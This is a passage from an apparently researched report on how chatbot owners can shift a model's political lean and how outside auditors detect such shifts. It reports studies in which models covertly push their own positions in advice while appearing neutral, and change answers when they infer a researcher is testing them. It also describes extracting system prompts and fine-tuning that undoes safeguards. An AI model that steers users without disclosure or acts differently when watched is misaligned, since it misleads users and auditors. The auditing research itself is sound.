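| Source | Share of English pages, 2013 | Share of English pages, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent public outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets barely increased, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the steep change after 2024 mainly to independent publishers blocking the crawlers. They applied 2025 judgements of editorial control to every year, but the 2022 judgements give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. An owner who updates a corpus with the latest crawl could therefore lose independent reporting unintentionally, and might need licences to get it back.

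Smaller languages are more exposed to decisions to include or drop one government's websites, which could noticeably change the mix of pages. State media of both kinds supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of each share came from controlled outlets.

### Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's training data

On 20 June 2025 (Ngo, 2025), Elon Musk posted that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which he suggested might be called Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. His reason, which The Decoder also reports, was that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". Business Today (2025) connects the plan with his request that month for politically incorrect "divisive facts".

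A capable model could correct some of the many errors in web text, but it needs a standard for what counts as an error, and on political subjects the owner could set that standard. If xAI had treated as an error the finding on right-wing violence that Musk disputed that month, the rewriting model could have removed it from thousands of documents. "Adding missing information" is also risky, because a model can invent details that the next model would then learn as facts.

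Rewriting sources could also be harder to notice than dropping them, because the list of websites used would not change. For example, an article from a left-leaning newspaper could stay in the corpus with its argument softened or its statistics replaced.

Musk's posts show what he intended, but not that xAI rewrote the corpus or trained a released model on it. Grok 4 came out only 19 days after the announcement, and Musk's complaint about the foundation model three days later indicates that the plan had not solved his problem by then. Grok 4.7's preference for Republicans in the midterm test doesn't prove that xAI carried out the plan either, since its prompt, search results or later training could explain the preference.

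### Cost, time and the difficulty of moving one issue

Tilde's model gives an idea of the minimum time and computing power needed to pretrain a model. Training took about 1.5 million processor-hours on 768 graphics processors, or roughly 81 days if all of them ran continuously. The model was trained on two trillion tokens, less than half as many as some models of similar size. A company would also need time to prepare the data beforehand and to fine-tune and test the model afterwards.

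The cost also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Bergmanis and colleagues could not afford to train comparison models that each left out one of their choices, so they cannot tell what effect their political filter had. A company could try different data mixes on small models first, but a large model may respond differently to the same data.

An owner who wants to change one stance may also find that the model's answer does not follow the documents on that issue. Pythia, for example, leaned slightly towards restricting migration, while its training documents leaned the other way overall. The model gave many invalid answers, however, so this result is uncertain. Feng and colleagues divided their data at Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. RoBERTa was further left on economics after training on the later posts from right-leaning Reddit communities than after training on the earlier ones.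 The researchers suggest that the later posts contained more hostility to the economic establishment. Data labelled "right-leaning" can contain a mixture of positions, and the model learns from all of them.

The effect also depends on the language of the question. The scripted articles in Waight and colleagues' experiment affected answers in Chinese most. They also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. An owner who checked only the English answers would underestimate the change.

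Continued pretraining avoids most of the expense of pretraining from scratch. Waight and colleagues chose a model that fit on a single graphics processor and trained a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. An owner could train an existing base model on a few thousand selected documents before fine-tuning it, although the fine-tuning might weaken their effect.

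## Which changes survive later training and new models

A political change to a chatbot can disappear when someone deletes the instruction behind it, a user argues against it over a long conversation, the company fine-tunes the model again, or a new base model replaces the old one. A change may survive some of these events but not others. For example, a system prompt can work on a new model, but it has no effect once someone deletes it. A fine-tuned stance survives any edit to the prompt but is lost when the company retires the model.

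### Deleting the instruction

A system prompt changes the odds of each answer while leaving the weights alone:

odds with the prompt = odds without the prompt × effect of the prompt.

Suppose a model without political instructions gives one right-leaning answer for every four left-leaning ones, which is odds of 1 to 4. A prompt that multiplies those odds by 20 raises them to 5 to 1, so 83% of the answers lean right. The prompt doesn't change the trained lean, so new conversations return to 1 to 4 once the owner deletes the prompt. Grok's fairly neutral business version, which lacked the public bot's instructions, fits this pattern. Source lists are equally easy to undo, because retrieved documents also reach the model as text.

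Bućan and colleagues argue that whoever writes a model's instructions can shift its starting political position, but some positions may remain out of reach however forceful the prompt. Removing such a limit requires fine-tuning, retraining or changing the model's internal state.

Deleting a prompt may have a less predictable effect on conversations already under way, since the model still processes its earlier replies. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined AI agents whose persona was no longer in the system prompt but remained in the conversation. Whether the agent kept the persona depended on what followed. The study was about identity, so it is only indirect evidence about opinions.

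### Long conversations

A prompt's effect can fade even while the prompt is in place. If the effect in the example above fell from 20 to 2, the odds of a right-leaning answer would drop to 1 to 2, and most answers would lean left again.

Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a model's gradual loss of an assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models' personality traits moved away from the assigned persona over a dialogue and towards those of the same model without a persona.

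*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one proposed cause of persona drift, which is that the prompt loses influence as other text accumulates. A 200-word instruction makes up 20% of the first 1,000 words of a conversation but only 2% of the first 10,000. Models don't weight all words equally, so the prompt's influence may not shrink in proportion.

Newer models still drift from their intended manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner, but condensing the earlier conversation into a summary did not reliably do so. An owner could therefore have the software repeat a political instruction at intervals, although the experiment measured tone and identity, not political stances.

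Two experiments with simulated debates suggest that political personas drift in a similar way. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) had a model play a Republican, a Democrat and a speaker with no assigned party, and repeatedly asked each to rate its views from 0 to 10. When the speaker with no party favoured one side, the opposing partisan's views shifted a lot towards that side. The partisans still moved towards the model's own lean when the researchers removed the third speaker, so they were not just giving in to a majority. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican personas shifted more than Democratic ones, as one would expect if the underlying models leaned left.

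A user who argues back can also change the answers of a model that has no persona. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models choose a side on moral dilemmas and safety questions, then choose again after ten rounds with another model that tried to change their position. GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases after a two-sided debate and in 72.7% after one-sided persuasion with facts. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%. Most of the change came early in the conversation. These rates are not for political opinions, and on the safety questions a change could mean that the model agreed to a request it had first refused.

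The same paper tested political opinions by having models read long texts, up to 80,000 words, by or about conservative and progressive figures. After reading, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of survey questions, Claude Sonnet 4 to 18.4% and GPT-5 to 13.5%. Answers generally moved toward the politics of the text, and conservative texts had the larger effect, probably because the models started out left of centre. Hiding the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the shift, so a text's general outlook seems to matter as well as its specific arguments.

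Geng and colleagues measured the answers immediately after the conversation or reading and did not test how long the shifts lasted. But the model's weights had not changed, so a new conversation should start from the political lean it learned in training, unless the chatbot saves a memory of the old conversation.

Trained behaviour can also drift even when the user doesn't argue with the model. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models without a system prompt stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

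### Further fine-tuning

A company may fine-tune a model again to improve its coding or safety, with no political purpose. Whether an earlier political change survives seems to depend on what the new data contains.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity. They compare the pretraining and fine-tuning data to two joined springs, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. When new training disturbs the model, their theory predicts roughly that

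pretraining data size × loss of fit to it = fine-tuning data size × loss of fit to it.

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data should therefore worsen 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes the model learned all the data together. Because real models learn in stages, and later data can influence them more, the formula is more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting its size.

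The researchers saved models at three points during fine-tuning and had each saved version write answers. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training loss was lower in the first direction for every model and dataset, though sometimes by a tiny margin, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

In the other test, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews were more positive at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

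If political lean behaves the same way, a rightward shift fine-tuned into a left-leaning base model would be easier to remove than to add. But Ji and colleagues did not test politics, and their second round of training directly opposed the first. A company's next update is unlikely to train directly against its own earlier political examples.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested a more typical sequence by fine-tuning four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on one of two general-purpose datasets, then applying preference training. Throughout, they tracked the stances in the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion.

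Fine-tuning set the stances early. WildChat is a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Fine-tuning on it raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's immigration answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on the other dataset, Alpaca, whose examples were mostly supportive, raised support for immigration by 15 points.

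The researchers then applied three preference-training methods with a widely used dataset, UltraFeedback. PPO is the standard method that uses a reward model, and SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting version. The share of supportive answers changed by these percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
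| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for DPO, but a rise of 20 or 27 points on climate change would be noticeable in a deployed chatbot. They attribute the general stability to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed in style or length.

To check this, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. With DPO, rewarding support raised Llama 3 3B's supportive answers on immigration by 53 points. Rewarding opposition moved the model only partway toward opposing immigration, because it rarely did so to begin with. PPO changed support by no more than two points in either direction, although it had more effect when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

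Together, the two papers suggest that a fine-tuned stance can survive later training that contains little opposing political material, but that a modest amount of directly opposing data can weaken it. Later training may also weaken the stance by accident, since even neutral data can shift a model's political test scores. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that a prompt's effect depended on which fine-tuned version received it. An owner would therefore need to repeat the political tests after every update, even if the system prompt stayed the same.

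The mixing experiment by Graham and colleagues does not show whether a shift would survive a later update, because they added the generic examples during the political training, not afterwards.

### Filtered pretraining data

Removing documents before pretraining can have a much more durable effect, at least on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

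The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' knowledge of the subject unchanged, but it quickly disabled a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model through later training.

The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one with the question. Likewise, a chatbot whose pretraining data left out a political scandal could describe the scandal if a web search returned a report on it.

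O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well on general tendencies, such as following a set of principles, as it does on precise knowledge. They tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. A model can infer how to argue for lower taxes from a huge range of text, while a fact about a laboratory method may appear in only a few documents.

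The result therefore probably applies better to political facts than to political opinions. A model trained without any reports of a massacre might stay unable to describe it unaided, but later fine-tuning could probably still make a model conservative even if its earlier training data left out conservative magazines. Partisan writing for that fine-tuning is plentiful, whereas O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of collecting good technical text would hold back someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge.

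They also had Claude rewrite a separate collection of biology texts to make them false, and added these to the last stage of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspect that the documents were too disconnected to teach a coherent false account. A company that rewrote its training data, as Musk proposed for Grok, could face the same problem, although softening political arguments is a different task from falsifying biology.

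### A new model under the same policy

Changes to a model's weights last only until the company replaces those weights, which may happen within months. For example, researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5.5 later in the year. A political policy can last much longer if the company keeps the files that express it and applies them to each new model.

| What the owner has | What a new base model requires |
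|---|---|
| System prompt or source list | Copy it and test the answers again |
| Rater guidelines | Grade new answers and repeat preference training |
| Fine-tuning examples | Repeat fine-tuning |
| Adapter or steering direction | Make a new one to fit the new weights |
| Selected pretraining documents | Include them before pretraining begins |

Reusing the same files on a new model doesn't guarantee the same result, because base models respond differently to the same ratings and mild prompts. But a dataset can have a similar effect on different models. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on WildChat made both Llama and Qwen models more neutral, although their developers had pretrained them separately.

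An owner who trains a new chatbot on an old one's answers may also carry over the old one's political behaviour unintentionally, as WildChat shows. The dataset was meant to teach general conversation, but models trained on it picked up some of the political neutrality in its examples. Bhatia and colleagues attribute those neutral examples to GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides.

If a company releases a model's weights for download, other people can keep running the old version after the company changes its guidelines, and the company cannot recall every copy.

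### Changes between versions

Chatbots can change between versions even when their owners announce no political aim. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues followed 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They asked 573 questions, each in 22 versions, about candidates, issues and the election process.

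To compare the answers, they converted each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far each day's list was from the average for that question:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

Here u is the list for one answer and v is the average list. The distance is zero if u and v point in the same direction and grows as the answer's content differs more from the usual. A lasting jump in the distance indicates that the answers changed, but not whether they moved left or right.

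The researchers found jumps around 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October jump was in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI's switch from the May version of the model to the August version. The other two had no clear explanation. The 3 September jump affected several Claude and GPT models at once. The researchers had requested a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so new weights probably didn't cause the jump in that model. Their Perplexity model also changed version on that date, so the jump may have come from a change in the study's own software.

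The changes were mostly small. Before 3 September, when asked about vote shares by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically explained that nobody could predict them accurately. Afterwards, it apologised and gave much the same explanation.

Larger political differences can appear between versions. For example, Grok's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test fell between two versions. But the drop may partly reflect differences in testing, because different teams tested the two versions, or deliberate changes by xAI, which openly promotes Grok on its politics.

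Answers also sometimes vary without any known update. Cen and colleagues used a setting that should have removed random variation, yet Gemini 1.0 Pro gave different answers on different days. Asked about recent stories that could affect Joe Biden's campaign, it focused once on his son's business dealings and another time on classified documents and his age. A tester who asked only once before an update and once after could easily mistake such variation for a political shift.

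## What outside testing can reveal

An outsider can often show that a chatbot's political answers have changed. It is harder to tell whether the change came from the model's weights or from the instructions and documents supplied with each question, and harder still to tell which kind of training caused a change in the weights.

### Detecting a change

To separate a real shift from ordinary variation, testers put the same questions to a chatbot at regular intervals, several times each, and record the date and the model version. They have to start before the change happens. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that nobody can find out afterwards how a chatbot would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time. Their AI Watchman project tests models every week on hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while Texas legislators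 were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, its measurements suggested that GPT-5 was refusing more prompts about abortion. Refusals returned to their usual level a week later, so a monthly test could easily have missed the increase. The timing does not show that the bill caused the change.

Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers might change as the 2024 campaign developed from questions whose answers should not depend on the news. If a chatbot's answers to the second kind shift, the likely cause is a change in the system.

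Some APIs offer dated model versions, which give testers more control. The method in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* starts by fixing the version. A tester can then put the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day, which removes the effect of events in between. Two versions are too few to establish a trend. The average of Phan and colleagues' two consistency scores fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. Companies also make many updates without announcing them, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns, so a model's name doesn't reliably identify the version being tested.

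The tester then has to check whether the difference exceeds the noise. Suppose a tester puts a set of immigration questions to a chatbot every day and averages the stance scores, counting support for restriction as positive. These are the averages for four days before a suspected update and four days after it:

| | First day | Second day | Third day | Fourth day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
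| Before | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| After | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

The average rose by 0.17. A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a gap of that size. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the tester tries every way of dividing the eight daily averages into two groups of four:

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

Only the real division and the same division with its two sides swapped, out of 70, give a gap of at least 0.17 in either direction. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time (2/70). With only three days on each side there are 20 divisions, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance 10% of the time (2/20), which is above the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance.

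Asking more questions each day makes the daily averages steadier. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of *n* independent answers has a typical error of 0.8/√*n*. With 100 answers, that error is 0.08. With 700, it is about 0.03, roughly the day-to-day variation in the example.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) used permutation tests on consumer apps. Five configurations of Mistral, Gemini and Claude scored the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because Vasilyev changed the order of the actions each day.

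Three changes stood out from this noise. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new interface, and the average size of its scores, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Fewer than one in 10,000 random divisions of the 30 days gave a gap that large. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments, rated reforms as less contested and gave a different end date for its training data. Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, then returned to normal. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and the cause is unknown.

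Vasilyev picked the five unusual Opus days by looking at the data, so a low probability is less convincing. The formal test therefore compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days after it. Testing many topics creates a similar problem, because a tester who checks 20 unchanged topics at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

A before-and-after test also works better for sudden changes than for gradual ones. *Changing Tunes* tracked 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The shifts often coincided with new releases, and the models hedged more over time.

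Frequent political testing is expensive, but a much cheaper check for changes in the service can indicate when to run it. Some APIs report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 API services every hour for more than four months and compared these probabilities over time. They found more than 35 likely changes. Checking one service this way costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. For APIs that don't report probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. Neither method identifies what changed, which could be the system prompt, the weights or just the hardware.

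### Working out which lever moved

Once a tester has confirmed a shift, the next step is to see where else it appears:

| Where the answers moved | Likely source | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| In the app only | The app's system prompt, source list or filters | A different model behind the app |
| In the app and the API, but only with search on | Retrieval | New or withdrawn web pages |
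| In the app and the API, even with search off | The weights | Hidden instructions added to API requests |

An app and an API can give different answers even when the owner has changed nothing. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine standard tests. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the app. The tests did not measure political lean, but a more sycophantic chatbot is also more likely to adopt a user's politics.

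A tester should therefore look at how the gap between app and API changes over time:

shift specific to the app = change in the app − change in the API.

If the app's average stance moves from −0.30 to +0.10 while the API's moves from −0.35 to −0.30, the shift specific to the app is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. This calculation assumes the app and the API run the same model throughout, which Wang and colleagues could not verify for the products they tested.

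If the owner has published its system prompt, or users have extracted it, the tester can add it to API requests, as the New York Times did with Grok's. If the shift then appears, the prompt is enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the prompt may be incomplete or out of date, or something else may be causing the shift. When Wang and colleagues tried this with publicly circulated prompts for five systems, the average size of the accuracy gap between app and API fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. An API can also add text of its own, as Grok's did in the Convovo study, so a request without a supplied prompt may still include instructions.

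Switching search off stops a chatbot from using live documents in its answers. Any political lean that remains can't come from those documents, although the model may have learned from the same websites in training. If the lean disappears, search probably contributed, but the test doesn't show why the search results were slanted. The model may also start refusing to answer, as Grok did in Convovo's test, which leaves few answers to compare. Some products don't let testers switch search off. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to ask the model in the Gemini app not to use it.

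For open models, a tester can compare the base model with the released one to see the combined effect of all the training after pretraining. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises research showing that this later training often moves models to the left. But some base models are unusable as a baseline. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered "no" all 1,222 times, and the tuned version did so 1,156 times. A political score based on such answers would mostly measure the model's tendency to say "no".

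Different changes to a model's training are hard to tell apart because they all alter the same weights. If a new model is more favourable to tax cuts, the owner may have added pretraining documents, written new fine-tuning examples or changed the rater guidelines, and a single release can include all three. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could not link the differences between the ten models they studied to any training approach, because the developers' published methods differed in too many ways.

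Timing and side effects give only partial clues to the cause. If answers change within hours, the owner can't have pretrained a new model, but it may have switched to one that it trained months earlier. A political lean that is much stronger in one language could come from pretraining text in that language, or from fine-tuning or filters specific to it. A shift that also affects answers on other topics could come from fine-tuning or from a persona in the system prompt.

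### Wording and the person asking

A change in the test can look like a change in the chatbot. How often Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' swap of politically loaded terms reversed a model's side depended heavily on the answer format:

| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of the multiple-choice reversals. It changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Building a political assumption into the question had an average effect of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for changing the terms. An immigration question with a built-in assumption might first mention pressure on public services or a contribution to economic growth.

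Scores also depend on the judge. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three AI judges for the free-text answers, and the open-weight models' reversal rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. If a tester changes judges partway through a study, the scores may jump even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Testers can avoid this by saving the original answers and rescoring them all with one judge.

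Information about the user also changes a model's answers. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added short biographies of the user, the difference between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

Törnberg and Schimmel found even larger shifts on 500 of the most partisan survey questions. When the asker stated no identity, the six models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The leftward shift may be smaller partly because the answers were already so far left.

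Törnberg and Schimmel argue that an ordinary audit is not neutral, because models infer who is testing them. In a follow-up, they asked the models to describe the likely asker, and 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, the models also predicted that the asker wanted the Democratic-leaning answer. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are weak evidence of its cause, but the large effect of an asker's stated identity does not depend on those accounts.

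Using the same wording and user identity in every test keeps their influence constant, but it can also hide a change that affects only some users. In Timoneda's test, scripted users revealed their politics in conversation before asking about abortion. Grok 3 shifted its stance towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. The average stance barely changed between the two versions. A repeated audit should therefore include several stated identities and report the results for each separately.

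Saved memories and earlier chats can add personal information that the tester didn't intend to include. Wang and colleagues switched off memory and asked each question in a new chat with a fresh browser profile. These precautions isolate the product's default behaviour, although many users will get more personalised answers.

### When direct questions miss the steering

A chatbot can pass a test of political balance and still push users towards one side when they want advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Advising or Convincing?* with six models and 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy. They first made each model choose a side, which they treated as its own position. In separate conversations, they had it argue for an assigned side, discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or advise a user who faced the decision personally.

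Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the model had chosen. If *a* is the score when the user leans towards the model's side and *b* is the score when the user leans against it, then

influence of the model's position = (a + b) / 2

influence of the user's position = (a − b) / 2.

For example, scores of +3 and +1 give the model's position an influence of 2 and the user's an influence of 1. The reply adjusts to the user but favours the model's side both times.

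When the researchers assigned a side, all six models argued for it with almost full strength. The assigned side had an average influence of 3.87 out of 4, and the model's own position had almost none. Anthropic's paired-prompt test uses similar requests, so it could miss the differences that appeared when the user wanted help thinking through a question. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's lean, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own side more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their policy replies.

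Across all subjects, 46% of replies in these discussions criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the model had chosen the opposite side, compared with 16% when it had chosen the same side. A model that was only playing devil's advocate would not show this difference. In 85% of the critical replies, the model presented no view as its own, so the user had no direct indication of its position.

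Direct questions therefore don't measure how much a model's positions affect its advice. Forcing a choice can only identify which side the model picks. Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions when it had to choose, but never stated a view of its own in 282 policy replies. An owner could make a chatbot push its existing positions harder without changing its score on a questionnaire or a paired-prompt test. To catch this, an audit needs pairs of advice requests that differ only in which way the user leans.

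The political effect may be modest, because all six models pushed their own views more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy. The researchers used only one English template for each kind of request and did not check the AI judges against human ratings. They conclude that training determines how strongly a model steers users, which is plausible, but for the closed models they could not rule out hidden instructions in the API.

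### What inside access would add

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for political positions that its answers don't show. Pradhan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of the three open models. Ministral's policy advice followed the user almost perfectly, yet the classifier could tell with 88% accuracy which side Ministral had chosen under forced choice, against a baseline of 53%. When the researchers pushed the internal states against the model's own side, the advice reversed in two of the three models. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, while a random push of the same strength did not reverse its advice.

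Internal measurements can be hard to interpret. Tam found that the released Llama model's internal states fell slightly on the Republican side of a partisanship classifier, while its answers were balanced. Most questionnaire studies, by contrast, find that such models lean left. The classifier's zero point depends on the texts used to train it, so a score just to one side of zero is weak evidence of a political lean.

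Researchers with access to the weights from before and after a shift could check whether they had changed. They could also run both versions with the same prompt and documents, and any systematic difference in the answers would have to come from the weights. When a company has published a model's weights, outsiders can use the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) to check whether a hosted service runs that model, since the provider may have substituted a smaller or compressed version to save money.

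Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, can show when a stance appeared. If a model is neutral on immigration after fine-tuning but favours restriction after preference training, the preference training produced the change. Researchers can make this comparison with OLMo 3, but not with closed models whose owners keep the checkpoints private.

Training records could then help explain why the stance changed at that stage. They might include the documents and examples, the rater guidelines, the reward weights and the date of each edit. But a suspicious file does not prove an effect, and neither does the surplus of left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues found in open training sets. Proof would require retraining the model without the suspected material, which is practical for a small fine-tuning set but very expensive for pretraining.

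Records of the deployed product would take fewer resources to use. A daily log of the model version, system prompt and search settings would let researchers recreate a past configuration and test it one part at a time. With such a log, they might be able to explain why Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on those five days in September. Outsiders can no longer investigate that change by asking the model more questions.

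## What owners disclose and what the law requires

Companies hold the records that could explain a change like the one in Claude Opus 5. They publish some by choice, and a few because a law or a contract requires it. This is roughly what outsiders could see in late 2026:

| Lever | What some owners publish | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The main prompts for Claude and Grok | Other companies' prompts, and text that software adds for each conversation |
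| Preference training | General rulebooks for behaviour | Instructions to raters, and reward weights |
| Retrieval | Cited pages and deals with publishers | Blacklists and ranking weights |
| Fine-tuning | A broad description of the data | The examples |
| Pretraining | Main sources and largest websites | How often each document appears |

### Published system prompts

Anthropic has published the main prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. xAI published Grok's prompts in May 2025, after the chatbot's "white genocide" replies, on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* called this a first for a leading AI company, but TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* said Anthropic publishes its prompts too.

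Other companies disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no prompts for their leading systems. Meta and DeepSeek released their models' weights, so anyone running those models could write their own prompt. But neither company disclosed the prompt it used in its own hosted service.

Even a published prompt can be incomplete. The institute cites Willison's finding that Anthropic's public version left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. These can affect political answers if they specify when to search or which sources to prefer. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* lists xAI's prompt files for the main assistant, the bot on X and several other features. The files are templates that software can fill in when a conversation begins, so the finished prompt may contain text that isn't in the file.

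### Is the published prompt the one in use?

Outsiders can check whether a company uses the prompt it publishes, but they can't be certain. The simplest test is to get the chatbot to repeat its instructions and compare them with the public version. If several users independently extract the same unpublished sentence, it is probably part of the real prompt. A perfect match doesn't prove that the company uses the published prompt, because a model trained after the prompt appeared online could have memorised it. The model may also repeat only some of its instructions.

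A tester can also count tokens. Some APIs report how many tokens of input the model processed, so

hidden tokens = reported input − tokens in the tester's own request.

The extra tokens in Convovo's requests to Grok are an example. The token count shows the length of the extra text but not its content, and consumer apps don't normally display the count.

The third test is to add the published prompt to API requests and compare the answers with the app's. The answers can differ even if the published prompt is accurate.

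xAI's own record gives a reason for caution, since its public history lacked one of the lines it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Willison called the company's manual process for updating the files inadequate and recommended that new prompts appear on GitHub automatically when xAI deploys them. That would prevent delays and forgotten updates, but readers would still have to trust that the automatic system covered every instruction. Someone with access to xAI's servers could check this by comparing the two texts directly.

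### Rulebooks for behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are public too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as part of an effort to build AI that more people can understand and help shape. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that five values now organise the guidance, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

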